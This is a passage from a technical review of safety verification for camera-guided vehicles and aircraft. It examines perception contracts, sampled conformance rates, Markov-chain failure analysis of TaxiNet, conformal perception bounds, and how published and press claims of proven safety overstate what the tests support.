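The landings also prove that the simulated system violates the requirement for the larger set of starting states, where the algorithm returned a counterexample. By Li and colleagues' definition, the system violates the requirement if even one run from the set leaves the corridor, so one failed landing would have been enough, and all 30 failed. The algorithm's stronger prediction, that every landing from the set fails, depends on conformance, as the safety theorem does. The 30 failures out of 30 are compatible with up to 9.5% of landings succeeding.

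### The stability theorem of 2025

The mismatch between full and partial conformance is most visible in the 2025 paper. Its Theorem 5 states that the algorithm outputs a full contract, but Proposition 4 supports only the target rate, again based on the samples used for fitting. Since Proposition 3 derives stability from a full contract, Theorem 5 would imply that the landing system is stable without any further condition.

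A system with 99% conformance is not necessarily stable in 99% of cases. Take the one-dimensional car again, with an offset of up to 1.2 m on either side of the centre, and let it move inwards continuously at a speed proportional to its estimated offset. Suppose the camera is perfect except when the car is in the strip between 50 and 51 cm to the left, where it returns zero. This strip makes up 0.4% of the range, so uniform sampling gives a conformance rate of 99.6%. But every car that starts more than 51 cm to the left, which covers 29% of all starting positions, moves inwards until it reaches the strip and stops there permanently.

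In this example, feedback leads the car into the bad states and keeps it there. These states appear rare under uniform sampling because the samples don't reflect how often the car visits them. A correct version of the theorem would state that the output satisfies correctness and, with a stated confidence, reaches the target rate under the sampling distribution. Deriving a probability of stability or safety from that rate requires a further argument about how errors follow one another.

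### When a violation does no harm

The researchers answer much of this by arguing that an estimate outside the contract need not cause a failure. Hsieh and colleagues make this point about the lane centre, and Astorga and colleagues write that a car breaking the strict invariant there is "not truly unsafe". The one landing that left the computed reachable set but stayed in its corridor is another example.

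The answer is correct, because a contract is sufficient for safety but not necessary. But if an aircraft lands safely after 14 of its estimates broke the contract, the theorem does not apply to that landing. Only the test landings then support the claim of safety, and they do not rule out a failure rate of up to 9.5%.

A modified proof could recover some of the theorem's strength by allowing the substitute system a limited number of arbitrary estimates per run in addition to the permitted ones. If the system's reachable set still fitted inside the corridor, a landing with that many violations would be safe. None of these papers includes such a proof, and using one would require a bound on the number of violations per run, which an average rate doesn't provide.

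The researchers also reply that they claim safety only under a condition, and their formal statements include it. The landing study concludes that the system is safe "if the perception pipeline" conforms to the contract, and it describes the successful simulations as evidence. Other passages omit the condition. The landing study's introduction describes environments in which "the system is proven to satisfy the requirement", and the drone section refers to a set of environments "that was proved safe". The introduction to Li and colleagues' 2025 paper likewise reports domains in which "the system is shown to be stable". The introductions do not give the contracts' targets, which were 90% for landing and 70% for the drone.

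### The account in the press

Quanta Magazine's article of 16 January 2024 claims more than the papers' introductions do. It says that engineers usually test a system until they are satisfied, then adds, "Testing alone, however, cannot provide guarantees. Mitra and his colleagues can." The contrast is misleading because the conformance half of the group's argument is itself testing. The group adds a proof of what follows if the tested property always holds, but their tests found exceptions. In the article's comparison, the landing contract corresponds to a speedometer that is within 5 miles per hour of the true speed in about nine readings out of ten.

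The article does state the condition several paragraphs later, where it says that the proof ensures safety if the vehicle stays within a range of uncertainty and "if the determination of that range is sufficiently accurate". It also quotes Mitra, who describes the result more carefully than the article does, as a "statistical guarantee" as to whether, and to what degree, a given network will meet the bounds. This is a fair description of Hoeffding's bound on held-out data. Just before this quotation, however, the article credits the team with showing that one can "prove numerically" that a network's uncertainty lies within certain bounds. Astorga and colleagues had written three months earlier that nobody can formally prove this part, and Mitra and colleagues repeat in their 2025 survey that DNN verification techniques cannot establish a perception contract.

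On 17 January, the University of Illinois's news site summarised the Quanta Magazine article in two sentences and left out the condition. It repeated that the team "managed to prove the safety" of lane tracking and aircraft landing, and added that the work will soon help to land drones on aircraft carriers.

According to the article, the aerospace company Sierra Nevada was testing the method for carrier landings, and Boeing planned to try it on an experimental aircraft later in 2024. Dragos Margineantu, Boeing's chief technologist for AI, reported that simulations showed better alignment with the runway. He named "determining the uncertainty in our estimates" as one of the biggest remaining challenges.

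## Which states and images the bounds were measured on

The published conformance rates are averages over images that the researchers rendered. Hoeffding's inequality uses such an average to bound the rate for further images from the same distribution, but not for images from other positions, other weather or a real camera. The table shows what each study's distribution contained.

| Study | States and sampling | Environment parameters | Images | Not varied |
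|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping, Hsieh and colleagues, 2022 | Offset ±1.2 m, heading ±15°; uniform, at least 300 per cell | Two, four or six lanes; day or dawn | Gazebo | Curves, worn markings, rain, other traffic |
| Lane keeping, Astorga and colleagues, 2023 | Same ranges, uniform, 24,144 images; then 800 drives | Same | Gazebo | Same |
| Crop rows, Hsieh and colleagues, 2022 | Offset ±0.228 m, heading ±30°; uniform | Three growth stages of corn, two of tobacco | Gazebo | Time of day, weather |
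| Crop rows, Astorga and colleagues, 2023 | Offset ±0.228 m, heading ±15° as printed; uniform, 7,733 images; then 400 runs | Five plant fields | Gazebo | Time of day, weather |
| Landing, Li and colleagues, 2023 | Range and distribution not stated; 40,000 images | Ambient light 0.2 to 1.2; sun angle −6° to 34° | Simulator | Wind; fog and rain in the reported analysis |
| Landing, Li and colleagues, 2025 | User-chosen distribution | Same light and sun ranges; or brightness 0.6 to 1 and snow 0 to 0.4 | Gazebo; Google Earth | Wind |
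| Drone racing, Li and colleagues, 2023 | Along the reference path; at least 5,756 images | Fog 0 to 1; light −1 to 0 | NeRF model of one laboratory | Wind, other rooms |

None of these images came from a camera on a moving vehicle. The Google Earth views come closest because they use satellite photographs.

The lane and crop studies sample offsets up to 0.3 times the width of the lane or row, but the vehicle reaches the boundary only at 0.5 times the width. The sampled sets therefore contain no images from the outer 40% of the permitted range.

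In the 2023 landing study, Li and colleagues let the user choose the distribution and refer readers to the case studies for the one they used. They describe it for the drone, but for the aircraft they give only the ranges of light and sun angle. The fitted rate would be near 91% for almost any range of states, but the radius and the range of lighting conditions that passes the check both depend on how far the samples lay from the reference path. The printed starting positions don't help determine that distance. They lie 3,010 to 3,020 m from the origin, whereas the approach begins 2,300 m from touchdown, so the origin must be somewhere other than the touchdown point.

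### The states a running vehicle visits

Uniform sampling ignores how much time the car spends in each state, so the conformance rate on the road can differ from the rate measured on uniform samples. Under the strict requirement, it would be lower for a car that stays near the lane centre. It can also be higher, but a higher rate does not rule out a dangerous fault.

Suppose LaneNet fails on every image in the corners of the grid, where the car is far from the centre and points outwards, and conforms everywhere else. If the corners make up 5% of the grid, uniform sampling gives a conformance rate of 95%. On the road, the car might enter a corner only once an hour, after a gust or a swerve. If it is then 1.2 m off the centre, points 15 degrees outwards and keeps its wheels straight because of the bad estimates, it leaves its lane after 12 steps. Only 12 of the hour's 36,000 estimates are bad,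 so the conformance rate for the drive is 99.97%, which is higher than the uniform rate even though the car leaves its lane once an hour.

Astorga and colleagues tested what appear to be the same learned contracts on uniformly drawn images and on images from test drives, using the relaxed requirement for both. In unsafe regions, the contracts agreed with the solver's labels about 96% of the time on the uniform images, but on images from the drives they agreed only 80% of the time with two features and 89% with four. The uniform figures are averages over regions, and agreement in the worst single regions was 72% and 81%. The figures for the drives seem to pool all pairs, so a car that spent much of its time in the worst region would lower the pooled figure even if agreement within each region were the same under both kinds of sampling.

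In the same results, the discs from the 2022 method agreed with the labels in an average of 96% of cases across safe regions, but in only 71% of cases in the worst of those regions.

Driving the vehicle gives more realistic states but less varied images. The crop robot in the 2023 study moves at 0.2 m/s, a fifth of its 2022 speed, so in each 10-second test run it covers 2 m of a row and takes an image every centimetre. A run yields more than 200 pairs but hardly tests whether the network works on a different stretch of plants.

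Recorded flights could supply realistic states, but these studies don't use them. *LARD 2.0*, the runway dataset mentioned earlier, comes with software that accepts any list of aircraft positions and attitudes, including ones from recordings of ADS-B, the system aircraft use to broadcast their positions in flight. Researchers could render images along thousands of recorded approaches and measure conformance on them. However, other aircraft flew those approaches, and a camera-guided aircraft with its own controller may drift differently.

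*LARD 2.0* also compares two detectors on states just outside the intended range. The first was trained to find only runways that the aircraft was approaching within set limits of position and attitude. The second was also trained to find runways for which some parameter exceeded its limit by up to a factor of two. Of 8,178 such runways in the test set, the first found 4,632 and the second found 7,808. The comparison exaggerates the first detector's weakness, because its training images showed these runways without marking them as targets. Even so, an error bound measured inside a range is a poor guide to the errors just beyond it, where a vehicle goes after it violates its contract.

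### Weather, roads and factors nobody listed

The environment in the lane studies consists of three roads, each shown by day and at dawn, which makes six scenes. Each cell has 300 images, or about 50 per scene. More images of these scenes would make the estimated conformance rate on them more precise, but would provide almost no information about the rate on other scenes.

If the researchers had drawn the six scenes at random from all the scenes the car might meet, and the contract had held on every image of all six, it could still fail on up to 39% of scenes, at 95% confidence. For the five plant fields, the limit is 45%. Since the researchers selected the scenes themselves, even these weak limits don't strictly apply.

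Hsieh and colleagues write that the designers of a real system may not know all the environment parameters, that the parameters may change over time, and that nobody knows exactly how they affect the image. They conclude that it makes no sense to prove anything mathematically about the sensor. Their samples can cover only the parameters they thought of, so no image includes an unlisted factor, such as a wet road that reflects headlights.

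The landing study varies its two parameters continuously, which is better than testing a few fixed scenes. But it describes the sun's position by a single angle to the runway, and a full description needs both height and compass direction. The glare patch in the landing domain is therefore a slice through a larger region whose shape nobody has mapped.

Li and colleagues define a run of the system as taking place in one environment, so light and fog stay constant throughout. The safety theorem doesn't need this restriction for the aircraft, whose observer uses one image at a time. The sun moves only about one degree during a four-minute approach, but a cloud can change the ambient light within seconds, and none of the 30 test landings included such a change.

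Constant conditions matter more for the drone because its particle filter's estimates also depend on earlier images. If fog thickens mid-flight, the filter starts from estimates based on clearer images. Samples from flights with constant fog don't include such changes, so the contract may not cover the resulting estimates, even if every fog level lies inside the operating domain.

The lack of wind in the landing model also narrows the range of images. The study's starting states have yaw angles within 0.06 degrees of the runway's direction. The operating domain of *LARD 2.0* allows up to 18.5 degrees to either side over the last 2.5 km and 24 degrees farther out. At such angles the runway appears off to one side of the image, where the network's errors may differ.

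### The same runway in five renderers

Rendered images also differ from camera images in ways unrelated to the listed parameters. Their textures are cleaner, their lighting is simpler, and they usually have no lens defects. *LARD 2.0* measures part of this difference by comparing renderers with one another.

The researchers, who include staff from Airbus and Thales, created a common file format for aircraft positions and rendered the same scenarios with five image generators. Three of them (Google Earth, Bing Maps and ArcGIS) lay satellite photographs over a model of the terrain, and Google Earth Studio adds three-dimensional buildings. The other two, X-Plane and Microsoft's Flight Simulator, are flight simulators. After the researchers removed faulty images, about 110,000 remained, from 18,000 for Bing Maps to 26,000 for Flight Simulator. All the images show good weather. The researchers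 used half of the 260 airports for training and the other half for testing, so no detector was tested on runways it had been trained on.

Eleven detectors shared the same architecture and training settings but used different training images. Five each used images from a single generator, five used images from all but one, and the last used images from all five. The detector trained only on X-Plane did well on X-Plane images and poorly on images from every other generator. The detectors trained only on Bing Maps or only on ArcGIS did reasonably well on each other's images, but less well on images from Google Earth and Flight Simulator. The detector trained on all five generators had the best average score.

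This is good evidence that the choice of renderer affects perception, since the scenarios and the weather were the same. Most of the contract studies use a single renderer for each vehicle, so a radius fitted to Gazebo images might be far too small for the same runway in Google Earth. The 2025 landing study used both sources, but with different environment parameters, so comparing its two domains would not isolate the effect of the renderer.

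The experiment is limited as evidence about contracts because it scores only whether a detector draws a box around the runway, the first of three stages in the landing system that the dataset is meant for. A contract bounds position errors, which arise after the later stages. The experiment also includes no test on real camera images, so it can't show how much better or worse a detector trained on synthetic images would do in flight. The first version of LARD includes labelled footage of real landings, and *LARD 2.0* cites a runway detector, YOLO-RWY, that its developers evaluated on both synthetic and real images. A similar test of position estimates would be directly relevant to a landing contract.

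The difference between rendered and real images could also make a contract too pessimistic. The crop-row network was taken already trained from CropFollow, a system built for real farm robots. If its training images were mostly photographs of fields, the network may do worse on Gazebo's plants than on real ones. Both crop-row papers show real and simulated images, but neither reports the network's errors on the real ones.

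*LARD 2.0* also describes an error that does not depend on image quality. The researchers started from a public database of runway corners, but its positions were usually wrong by a few metres, and sometimes by more after a runway was repainted. The same coordinates appeared in slightly different places in each of the five generators, so the researchers had to measure the corners separately for each one.

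The landing system in the contract studies computes the aircraft's position from the recorded coordinates of points on the runway. If those coordinates are all 2 m too far to the left, the computed position is also 2 m too far to the left, even when the network finds every point perfectly. The coordinates are exact in a simulator but may not be at a real airport, where a 2 m error would be more than half of the 3.6 m that defines the target set in the 2025 study. A careful survey of the runway can prevent this error, which would not show up in more images rendered under different light.

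### What a documented operating domain contains

Hsieh and colleagues cite a 2021 concept paper by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) as an aerospace example of the guidance regulators have begun to write on machine learning. They write that a method that could prove a system safe across a whole range of environments could provide a scientific basis for specifying operating domains and help direct expensive field tests. But they call it unreasonable to look for such a method, because nobody fully knows how the images and the network's output depend on the environment. They make the weaker claim that their own method's conformance maps can inform the definition of an operating domain.

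*LARD 2.0* shows in more detail how a dataset can document its domain. It cites work by Cappi and colleagues, who translate requirements on the whole landing system into requirements on the images and check the dataset against them. The domain in *LARD 2.0* covers distances from 6,000 to 280 m before the runway threshold, up to 3 degrees to either side, and descent angles from 1.8 to 5.2 degrees. It limits pitch, roll and yaw, with tighter limits on roll and yaw closer to the runway. It also specifies which airports and runway markings are included, and good weather. For every runway, the researchers drew ten uniform samples in each of three distance bands.

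The 2023 landing study documents light and sun angle in more detail than *LARD 2.0*, and its irregular map is more informative than a general condition of good weather. But it doesn't state which aircraft positions and attitudes its samples cover, so nobody can compare them with the approaches real aircraft fly. The lane and crop studies give the ranges of states they cover, but describe their environments as short lists of scenes. A combined specification would need *LARD 2.0*'s detail about geometry and the contract studies' detail about light, in units that an aircraft can measure.

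### Samples from the real vehicle

Li and colleagues list a change of sampling distribution as a limitation of their method and call for techniques to detect such shifts and adapt to them. No one can tell from a simulator alone whether a shift has occurred. Astorga and colleagues recommend testing contracts on images gathered in the field as well as on synthetic ones, and Hsieh and colleagues note that one could sample on the actual vehicle "at a higher cost".

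Repeating the lane study outdoors would take roughly 800 hours, assuming it takes one minute to place the car, measure its position and take a picture. The finest grid needs 48,000 images from positions spread evenly over the lane. Half of them must show dawn, so with half an hour of suitable light each day, the dawn images alone would take 800 mornings. For the aircraft, consecutive frames share the same weather and nearly the same view. Taking only one independent sample from each approach would require 40,000 approaches and about 2,600 hours of flying, some of it deliberately off course.

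The ground truth also has to be much more accurate than the contract. The lane contract's radius is at most about 19 cm when the car is 1.2 m from the lane centre and parallel to the lane, and under 2 cm near the centre. Ordinary GPS has errors of a metre or more, so it can't be used to check whether an estimate lies inside such a disc.

*Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) describes a physical experiment in which a quadcopter built on a DJI F450 frame has to land on a pad in a space 6 m long, 6 m wide and 3 m high. A Vicon motion-capture system, which tracks objects with fixed cameras around the room, measures the quadcopter's position. The quadcopter's onboard camera locates the pad by a printed marker, and the software combines the two measurements to compute where the pad is in the room.

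The perception error arose mainly because the camera and the Vicon system were not synchronised. If the quadcopter flies at 1 m/s and the two measurements are 50 milliseconds apart, the pad's computed position is off by 5 cm. If the quadcopter also turns at 1 radian per second with the pad 2 m away, the turn can shift the position by another 10 cm. Rendering one image for each exact state involves no such delay, so an error bound measured that way would not have included the largest error in this system.

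Real samples include timing errors, lens dirt and other factors that nobody listed, as long as these occur during the test. Checking an existing contract also takes far fewer than 48,000 of them. If engineers draw about 300 independent samples from the real operating conditions and all of them conform, they can rule out a violation rate above 1% at 95% confidence. At one image a minute, this takes about five hours, although the hours would have to be spread over the seasons, roads and times of day that the claim covers. Such a test would show whether a bound fitted in a simulator is badly wrong on the road, but it would not establish conformance in every state.

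Engineers would have to repeat part of this work after changing the system. A new camera or network changes the estimates. A new controller does not change the estimate for a given image, but it changes which states the vehicle visits, so a conformance rate measured on drives with the old controller no longer applies.

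## Carrying perception error rates through the closed loop

A contract proof requires every estimate to stay within an error bound, but tests of the contracts repeatedly found estimates outside it. Other researchers instead estimate how often each kind of error occurs, put these rates into a model of the vehicle, and compute the probability that the vehicle fails. This result is weaker than a proof of safety, but it can be computed even for a network that is wrong one time in ten. It also depends on how the errors in successive images are related, which does not affect the contract theorem.

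### TaxiNet as a Markov chain

Boeing is developing an experimental system that keeps an aircraft on the centreline of a taxiway. Its neural network, TaxiNet, estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error from a 360 by 200 pixel colour image. The aircraft must stay within 8 m of the centreline, and its heading must stay within 35 degrees of the centreline's direction. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues compute the probability that the aircraft exceeds either limit.

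The first step is to make the system discrete. The aircraft has five possible positions (far left, left, centre, right, far right) and three headings (left, straight, right), and the controller can go straight, turn left or turn right. If a centred aircraft turns right, it moves one position to the right and points right. From there, going straight moves it another position to the right, turning left makes it point straight again, and turning right again breaks the heading limit.

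In the model, a confusion matrix replaces the camera and the network. The matrix counts how often the network outputs each class for each true class across 11,108 test images. The aircraft points straight in 7,035 of these images, and TaxiNet classifies 4,748 of them as straight, 2,139 as pointing left and 148 as pointing right. An aircraft pointing straight in the model therefore appears to point left with a probability of 30.4%. At each step, the model draws position and heading estimates at random from these rates, the controller picks a command, and the aircraft moves. The result is a Markov chain, a random process in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present one. PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, adds up the probabilities of all paths that end in a failure.

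The shortest path off the taxiway has three steps. An aircraft that is centred and pointing straight wrongly turns right with probability 26.6%, mostly because it appears to point left. It then wrongly goes straight with probability 19.9%, which takes it to the far right, and wrongly goes straight again with probability 17.2%, which takes it off the taxiway. Multiplying these gives a probability of 0.9% for the whole path.

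Păsăreanu and colleagues also analyse a version of the system with a run-time check. The check uses rules about values inside the network that often accompany large errors, and it rejects 1,983 of the test images. After a rejection the system takes another image, and after ten rejections in a row it stops. The paper plots the failure probabilities only as curves, but readers can recompute them from the printed error rates.

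| | Without check | With check |
|---|---|---|
| Position class correct | 62.4% | 65.8% |
| Heading class correct | 70.0% | 76.0% |
| Leaves the taxiway within 3 steps | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| Turns too far within 3 steps | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| Leaves the taxiway within 29 steps | 21% | 14% |
| Turns too far within 29 steps | 25% | 13% |

These figures apply to the model much more than to Boeing's aircraft. TaxiNet's average position error is only 1.2 m, but in the model an error that crosses the border between two classes can trigger a turn that moves the aircraft a whole position sideways. The model also doesn't specify how long a step lasts, so nobody can convert the 21% into a rate per hour of taxiing. Comparing the columns is more useful. Rejecting the suspicious images improves the position estimates by only about three percentage points, yet it cuts the probability of leaving the taxiway within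 29 steps by a third.

Because the error rates are estimates, Păsăreanu and colleagues use a second tool, FACT, to turn the counts into a confidence interval for the failure probability, at confidence levels from 95% to 99%. FACT first derives a formula for the failure probability in terms of the unknown error rates, then finds the formula's lowest and highest values over all rates compatible with the counts. FACT could not get beyond three steps within two hours.

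To get that result, the researchers also had to leave out every error that never occurred in the test images. One such error, reporting an aircraft on the far left as being on the right, can make the controller steer straight off the taxiway. It occurred in none of the 398 images taken from the far left, but its true rate could still be as high as 0.75% at 95% confidence.

The confidence level accounts only for chance variation in which test images were sampled. Păsăreanu and colleagues state two further assumptions, that the distribution of images stays fixed and that the test images are independent samples from it. The failure probability applies to one run of a given number of steps. It depends on a third assumption, built into the Markov chain, that the perception error is drawn at random again at every step.

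### Errors that come singly and errors that come in runs

Suppose a taxi run has 100 images and 2% of all estimates are wrong in each of two cases. In the first, each estimate is wrong with a probability of 2%, independently of the others. In the second, the probability of an error is 0.41% after a correct estimate and 80% after a wrong one, so errors last for five images on average. The table gives the probability that the run fails for a vehicle that fails at its first wrong estimate and for one that fails after three wrong estimates in a row.

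| The vehicle fails after | Independent errors | Errors in runs of five on average |
|---|---|---|
| one wrong estimate | 86.7% | 34.6% |
| three wrong estimates in a row | 0.08% | 23.4% |

When errors come in runs, the fragile vehicle is less likely to fail because more drives have no errors, but the vehicle that can recover from one or two errors is about 300 times as likely to fail. Feedback makes most vehicles resemble the second kind. The error rate alone therefore doesn't determine the failure probability, and whether runs raise or lower that probability depends on the vehicle.

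There is good evidence that TaxiNet's errors persist from one frame to the next. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) reports parts of the network's confusion matrices for bright and dark conditions. When the aircraft was centred and pointed straight, the network classified both position and heading correctly in 964 bright images and put the heading in one particular wrong class in 44. In dark images, it was correct 499 times and made the same heading error 621 times. Darkness lasts for many frames, so if the network makes this error once in the dark, it will probably make it again in the next frame.

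The counts published in 2023 are consistent with a large effect. TaxiNet reported "pointing left" for 10.7% of the images in which the aircraft pointed right, and for a larger share of the images with each of the other two headings. The counts would be the same if, in 10.7% of runs, the light made the network report "pointing left" in every image. About nine in ten of those runs would fail within three steps, because the controller would keep correcting a heading that the aircraft doesn't have. Those failures alone would bring the failure probability to 9.6%, while the Markov chain gives 2.6% for both kinds of failure together. The true probability is presumably somewhere in between, but a confusion matrix can't determine where, because it doesn't record which images belong to the same run.

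The run-time check has the same weakness. It rejects 17.9% of images, so if rejections are independent, the probability of ten in a row is about 3 in 100 million. But if glare or dirt on the lens causes one rejection, the next nine images will probably fail too. The system would then stop far more often than the model predicts, which is safe but might make it useless in low sun.

One remedy is to use a separate matrix for each condition. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* looks for a number ε such that, if the probability of failing at the next step is at most ε in every scenario, it is still at most ε after a further step in any of them. A solver checks this for all probability distributions over the states. When the check succeeds, an aircraft that initially satisfies this bound survives n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^n, even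 if the light changes in the worst possible order. The method still assumes that errors within each scenario are independent from one step to the next, so it covers persistent causes of error only if someone has listed them as scenarios.

### The weakest condition on the estimates

In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), from the same research group, leave the network out of the analysis. They use only the controller and the aircraft's motion to work out which sequences of estimates keep the aircraft safe. Their method is close to the perception contracts of Hsieh and colleagues, but it doesn't need the images that those contracts use to fit the centre of each allowed set.

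The smallest version of the model has three positions and three headings. The researchers first confirm that the aircraft is safe with perfect estimates. They then let the estimates take any value, mark every state in which a limit is broken, and work backwards to find the estimates that lead there. Blocking those estimates leaves the weakest assumption, which a network satisfies if and only if the aircraft is safe with that network.

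The result can also take the form of a separate rule for each true state. Take an aircraft that is between 2.7 and 8 m to the right of the line and points between 11.7 and 35 degrees further right. Only a left turn is safe. Three of the nine possible estimates make the controller turn left:

- right of the line, pointing right (the truth)
- right of the line, pointing straight
- on the line, pointing right

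The network may get either the position or the heading wrong here, and some of these mistakes are harmful. In contract terms, these three estimates are M(x) for this state. Boeing, the industry partner, uses such rules to help decide what to require of the network.

Păsăreanu and colleagues write that formally checking the condition against the network and the camera is infeasible, for the same reasons that apply to contracts. They suggest checking the rules on labelled test images one frame at a time, which again produces a conformance rate. They also suggest monitoring the estimates while the aircraft taxis and stopping it when a sequence of estimates violates the assumption.

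This monitor avoids the need for ground truth that limited the monitoring proposed by Astorga and colleagues, but only because the model aircraft starts from a known state and responds to each command in exactly one way. Each estimate determines a command, and the commands so far determine where the aircraft is. The monitor for the smallest model has seven states, and the model aircraft can reach exactly seven true states, so the monitor in effect tracks position by dead reckoning. A real aircraft needs a camera because wind, tyre slip or an uneven taxiway makes the tracked position drift away from the real one. When that happens, the guarantee no longer applies.

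The monitor would also stop the aircraft often. PRISM confirms that the monitored model never breaks its limits, but the probability of a stop approaches 1 as the run gets longer. It rises more slowly with the more accurate of two networks. With the error rates in the printed code, the aircraft has a 7.7% chance of being stopped within its first two decisions. These probabilities are calculated from a confusion matrix, assuming that errors are independent. The safety guarantee for the monitored model doesn't need that assumption, because it holds for every sequence of estimates.

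### A guarantee inside a guarantee

Sampling error in the rates and a change of environment are separate problems, and *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* assigns each its own probability. Sayan Mitra is one of its four authors. The method divides the states into tiles and collects estimates in each tile. From these it computes an interval for the probability of each possible estimate, using the exact binomial method of Clopper and Pearson. The model then contains a whole range of probabilities for every transition, and the model checker chooses the worst combination. If even that combination is safe with a probability of at least 1 − β, the paper concludes

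P_data [ P_run ( the run is safe ) ≥ 1 − β ] ≥ 1 − α

The inner probability applies to one run, and its randomness comes from the environment, such as image noise. The outer probability is how often the intervals would contain the true rates if one repeated the whole data collection. Both apply to the environment in which the data were collected. The formal model draws a new environment value at every time step, so, as with TaxiNet, it does not cover a lens that stays dirty or a sun that stays low.

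In the first case study, a simulated agent has to reach a point in a square 12 units wide, using noisy estimates of where the point is. The researchers use 576 tiles with 200 estimates each and set α to 5%. The verified lower bound on the probability of success ranges from 69% to 84%, depending on the starting position. The agent always succeeded in four tests without any change of environment, so the bound is very conservative. Much of this gap comes from the size of the tiles. In a separate comparison, reducing the tile width from one unit to half a unit raised the bound from 3.6% to 99.98%.

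The 95% confidence level needs the same correction as the one for the 160 lane-keeping cells. The theorem requires every tile to be correct at once, but the algorithm as printed divides α only among the possible estimates within a tile, not among the tiles. An average of up to 29 of the 576 tiles could contain a wrong interval.

The third step checks whether the model still fits in a new environment. For each tile, the method starts from a uniform prior over the probabilities of the estimates and updates it with counts from the new environment. It then computes how much of the updated belief lies inside the old intervals. This share, 1 − γ, is a degree of belief given a prior and one set of data, whereas the 95% describes repeated data collection. If the share is high, the paper applies the safety bound to the new environment with confidence 1 − γ.

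The researchers take the median over all tiles to get a single number, explaining that the minimum would mostly reflect tiles with very few data. The median is a sensible choice for detecting a change, but the theorem requires the true probabilities to lie inside the intervals in every tile. If the validation runs visited only 40 tiles and the median were 0.78, the belief that this holds in all 40 would be under 1%, since the method treats the tiles separately and the beliefs for each tile multiply. The reported medians are therefore not the 1 − γ of the theorem.

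The median correctly classified every data set tested. The four from the unchanged environment scored between 0.65 and 0.78, and the ten from changed environments all scored zero. But the changes were drastic enough to shift the estimates by 2.45 to 3.0 units, more than the target's radius of 2.0, and the agent's success rate fell from 100% to 50% or less. The evaluation excluded smaller shifts because they couldn't be clearly labeled as inside or outside the model. The median remains untested on a moderate loss of visibility, which is the harder case in practice.

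The second case study does use images. In the mountain car problem, a standard machine learning exercise, a car with a weak engine has to swing back and forth in a valley to reach the top of a hill. A network estimates the car's position from a noisy picture. The paper reports a verified success probability of 99.91% from states such as position 0.2 at a speed of 0.07. The goal is at 0.45 and the car's top speed is 0.07, so a car starting there is four steps from the top and has already done the difficult part, building up speed in the valley.

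### One run as one sample

Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, deal with correlated errors by treating each complete run, rather than each estimate, as a sample. They divide the state space into M regions and, for each run, keep only the largest perception error in each region. Conformal prediction, described earlier for single estimates, then gives a bound for each region. In a new run, the largest error in a region exceeds that region's bound with probability at most α/M. By the union bound, all errors in the run stay within their bounds with probability at least 1 − α.

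The errors within a run can depend on each other in any way, because the method compares only whole runs, which are independent. Fog that lasts for an entire run counts as one run with large errors.

As in a contract proof, Waite and colleagues then compute the reachable set under these bounds. The vehicle stays inside this set for the whole run with a probability of at least 1 − α, here 95%. This probability is per run, unlike the landing study's conformance rates, which are per image, and it does not drop when the proof extends it from the bounds to the vehicle's path.

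They test the method on the mountain car with 4,000 simulated runs, using 500 to choose the regions, 1,500 to compute the bounds and 2,000 for testing. With seven regions and α at 5%, each bound is roughly the tenth-largest of 1,500 run maxima. The widest reachable set over 90 steps measures 0.115, on a track 1.8 long, compared with 0.225 for an earlier method whose bounds vary with time instead of state. The new method takes about 5,200 seconds to compute, compared with 1,000 for the earlier one, because a reachable set that touches several regions has to be split.

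However, the case study hardly tests the method's main advantage. The only disturbance is a blur of fixed strength, so the same position always gives the same picture and the same error. The car starts at rest, its controller receives the true speed, and the equations contain no other randomness. The runs therefore differ only in starting position.

Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, extend the method to regions in several dimensions and add a one-tenth-scale racing car with LiDAR, a laser distance sensor. They also let confidence levels differ between regions, as long as the permitted violations add up to α. Regions with large errors can then use most of the allowance, which tightens the bounds where they were widest. The paper states that errors within a run may be correlated.

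The same idea would work for the landing system. Li and colleagues could have recorded the largest ratio of error to the contract's radius in each of their 30 test landings, then multiplied the radius by the largest of the 30 ratios. A further landing would satisfy the resulting contract from start to finish with a probability of at least 30/31, or about 97%, averaged over the sets of 30 landings they might have flown. The safety theorem would then apply to whole landings if the reachable set for the new radius still fitted inside the corridor.

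If all 30 landings are safe, the same argument about ranks shows that the next one is safe with a probability of at least 30/31, also about 97%, without any contract or reachable set. Likewise, if all 1,500 mountain car runs reached the goal, the failure rate is below 0.2% at 95% confidence, far lower than the 5% that the conformal bounds allow. As long as the bounds hold only for runs with the same starting distribution, environment and controller, counting failures is the better way to estimate how often the system fails. The reachable sets also show where the vehicle can be at each moment, which Waite and colleagues want to use for monitoring and for planning around other vehicles.

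The bounds would be more useful if they still held after a change of controller or a move from a simulator to a real vehicle, because anyone counting failures instead would have to start again after either change. Waite and colleagues name both as future work. Runs with a new controller might spend most of their time in a region that the recorded runs crossed in a few steps. The largest error in such a run would tend to be larger, even with the same network and light.

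## Perception bounds proved from a camera model or an image generator

A perception bound that holds for every image from every state in a region stays valid when the controller changes. To prove such a bound, researchers need a mathematical description of how a state becomes an image. They combine this description with the perception network and run a neural-network verifier on the result. The verifier is a program that bounds a network's output for all inputs in a given set.

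Write the image as g(x, z), where x is the vehicle's state and z stands for anything else that changes the picture, such as the light. For a network N and a contract M, the verifier has to show that

N( g(x, z) ) ∈ M(x) for every state x in the region and every z in a set Z

This is the conformance condition with a modelled image in place of the real one. If every image that the real camera takes in state x equals g(x, z) for some z in Z, the real system conforms too, and no sampling is needed to establish this. In practice, researchers model a simpler set of images and assume that the real ones belong to it.

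### One calculation for camera and network

Suppose a car's offset d is between 0 and 1 m, and its camera has two pixels with brightness d and 1 − d. The network subtracts the second pixel from the first, adds 1 and halves the result, which gives exactly d. If the verifier uses only the fact that each pixel lies between 0 and 1, it has to allow any estimate from 0 to 1 m, so the error could be up to 1 m. If it also uses the formulas for the pixels, the terms cancel and the error is provably zero.

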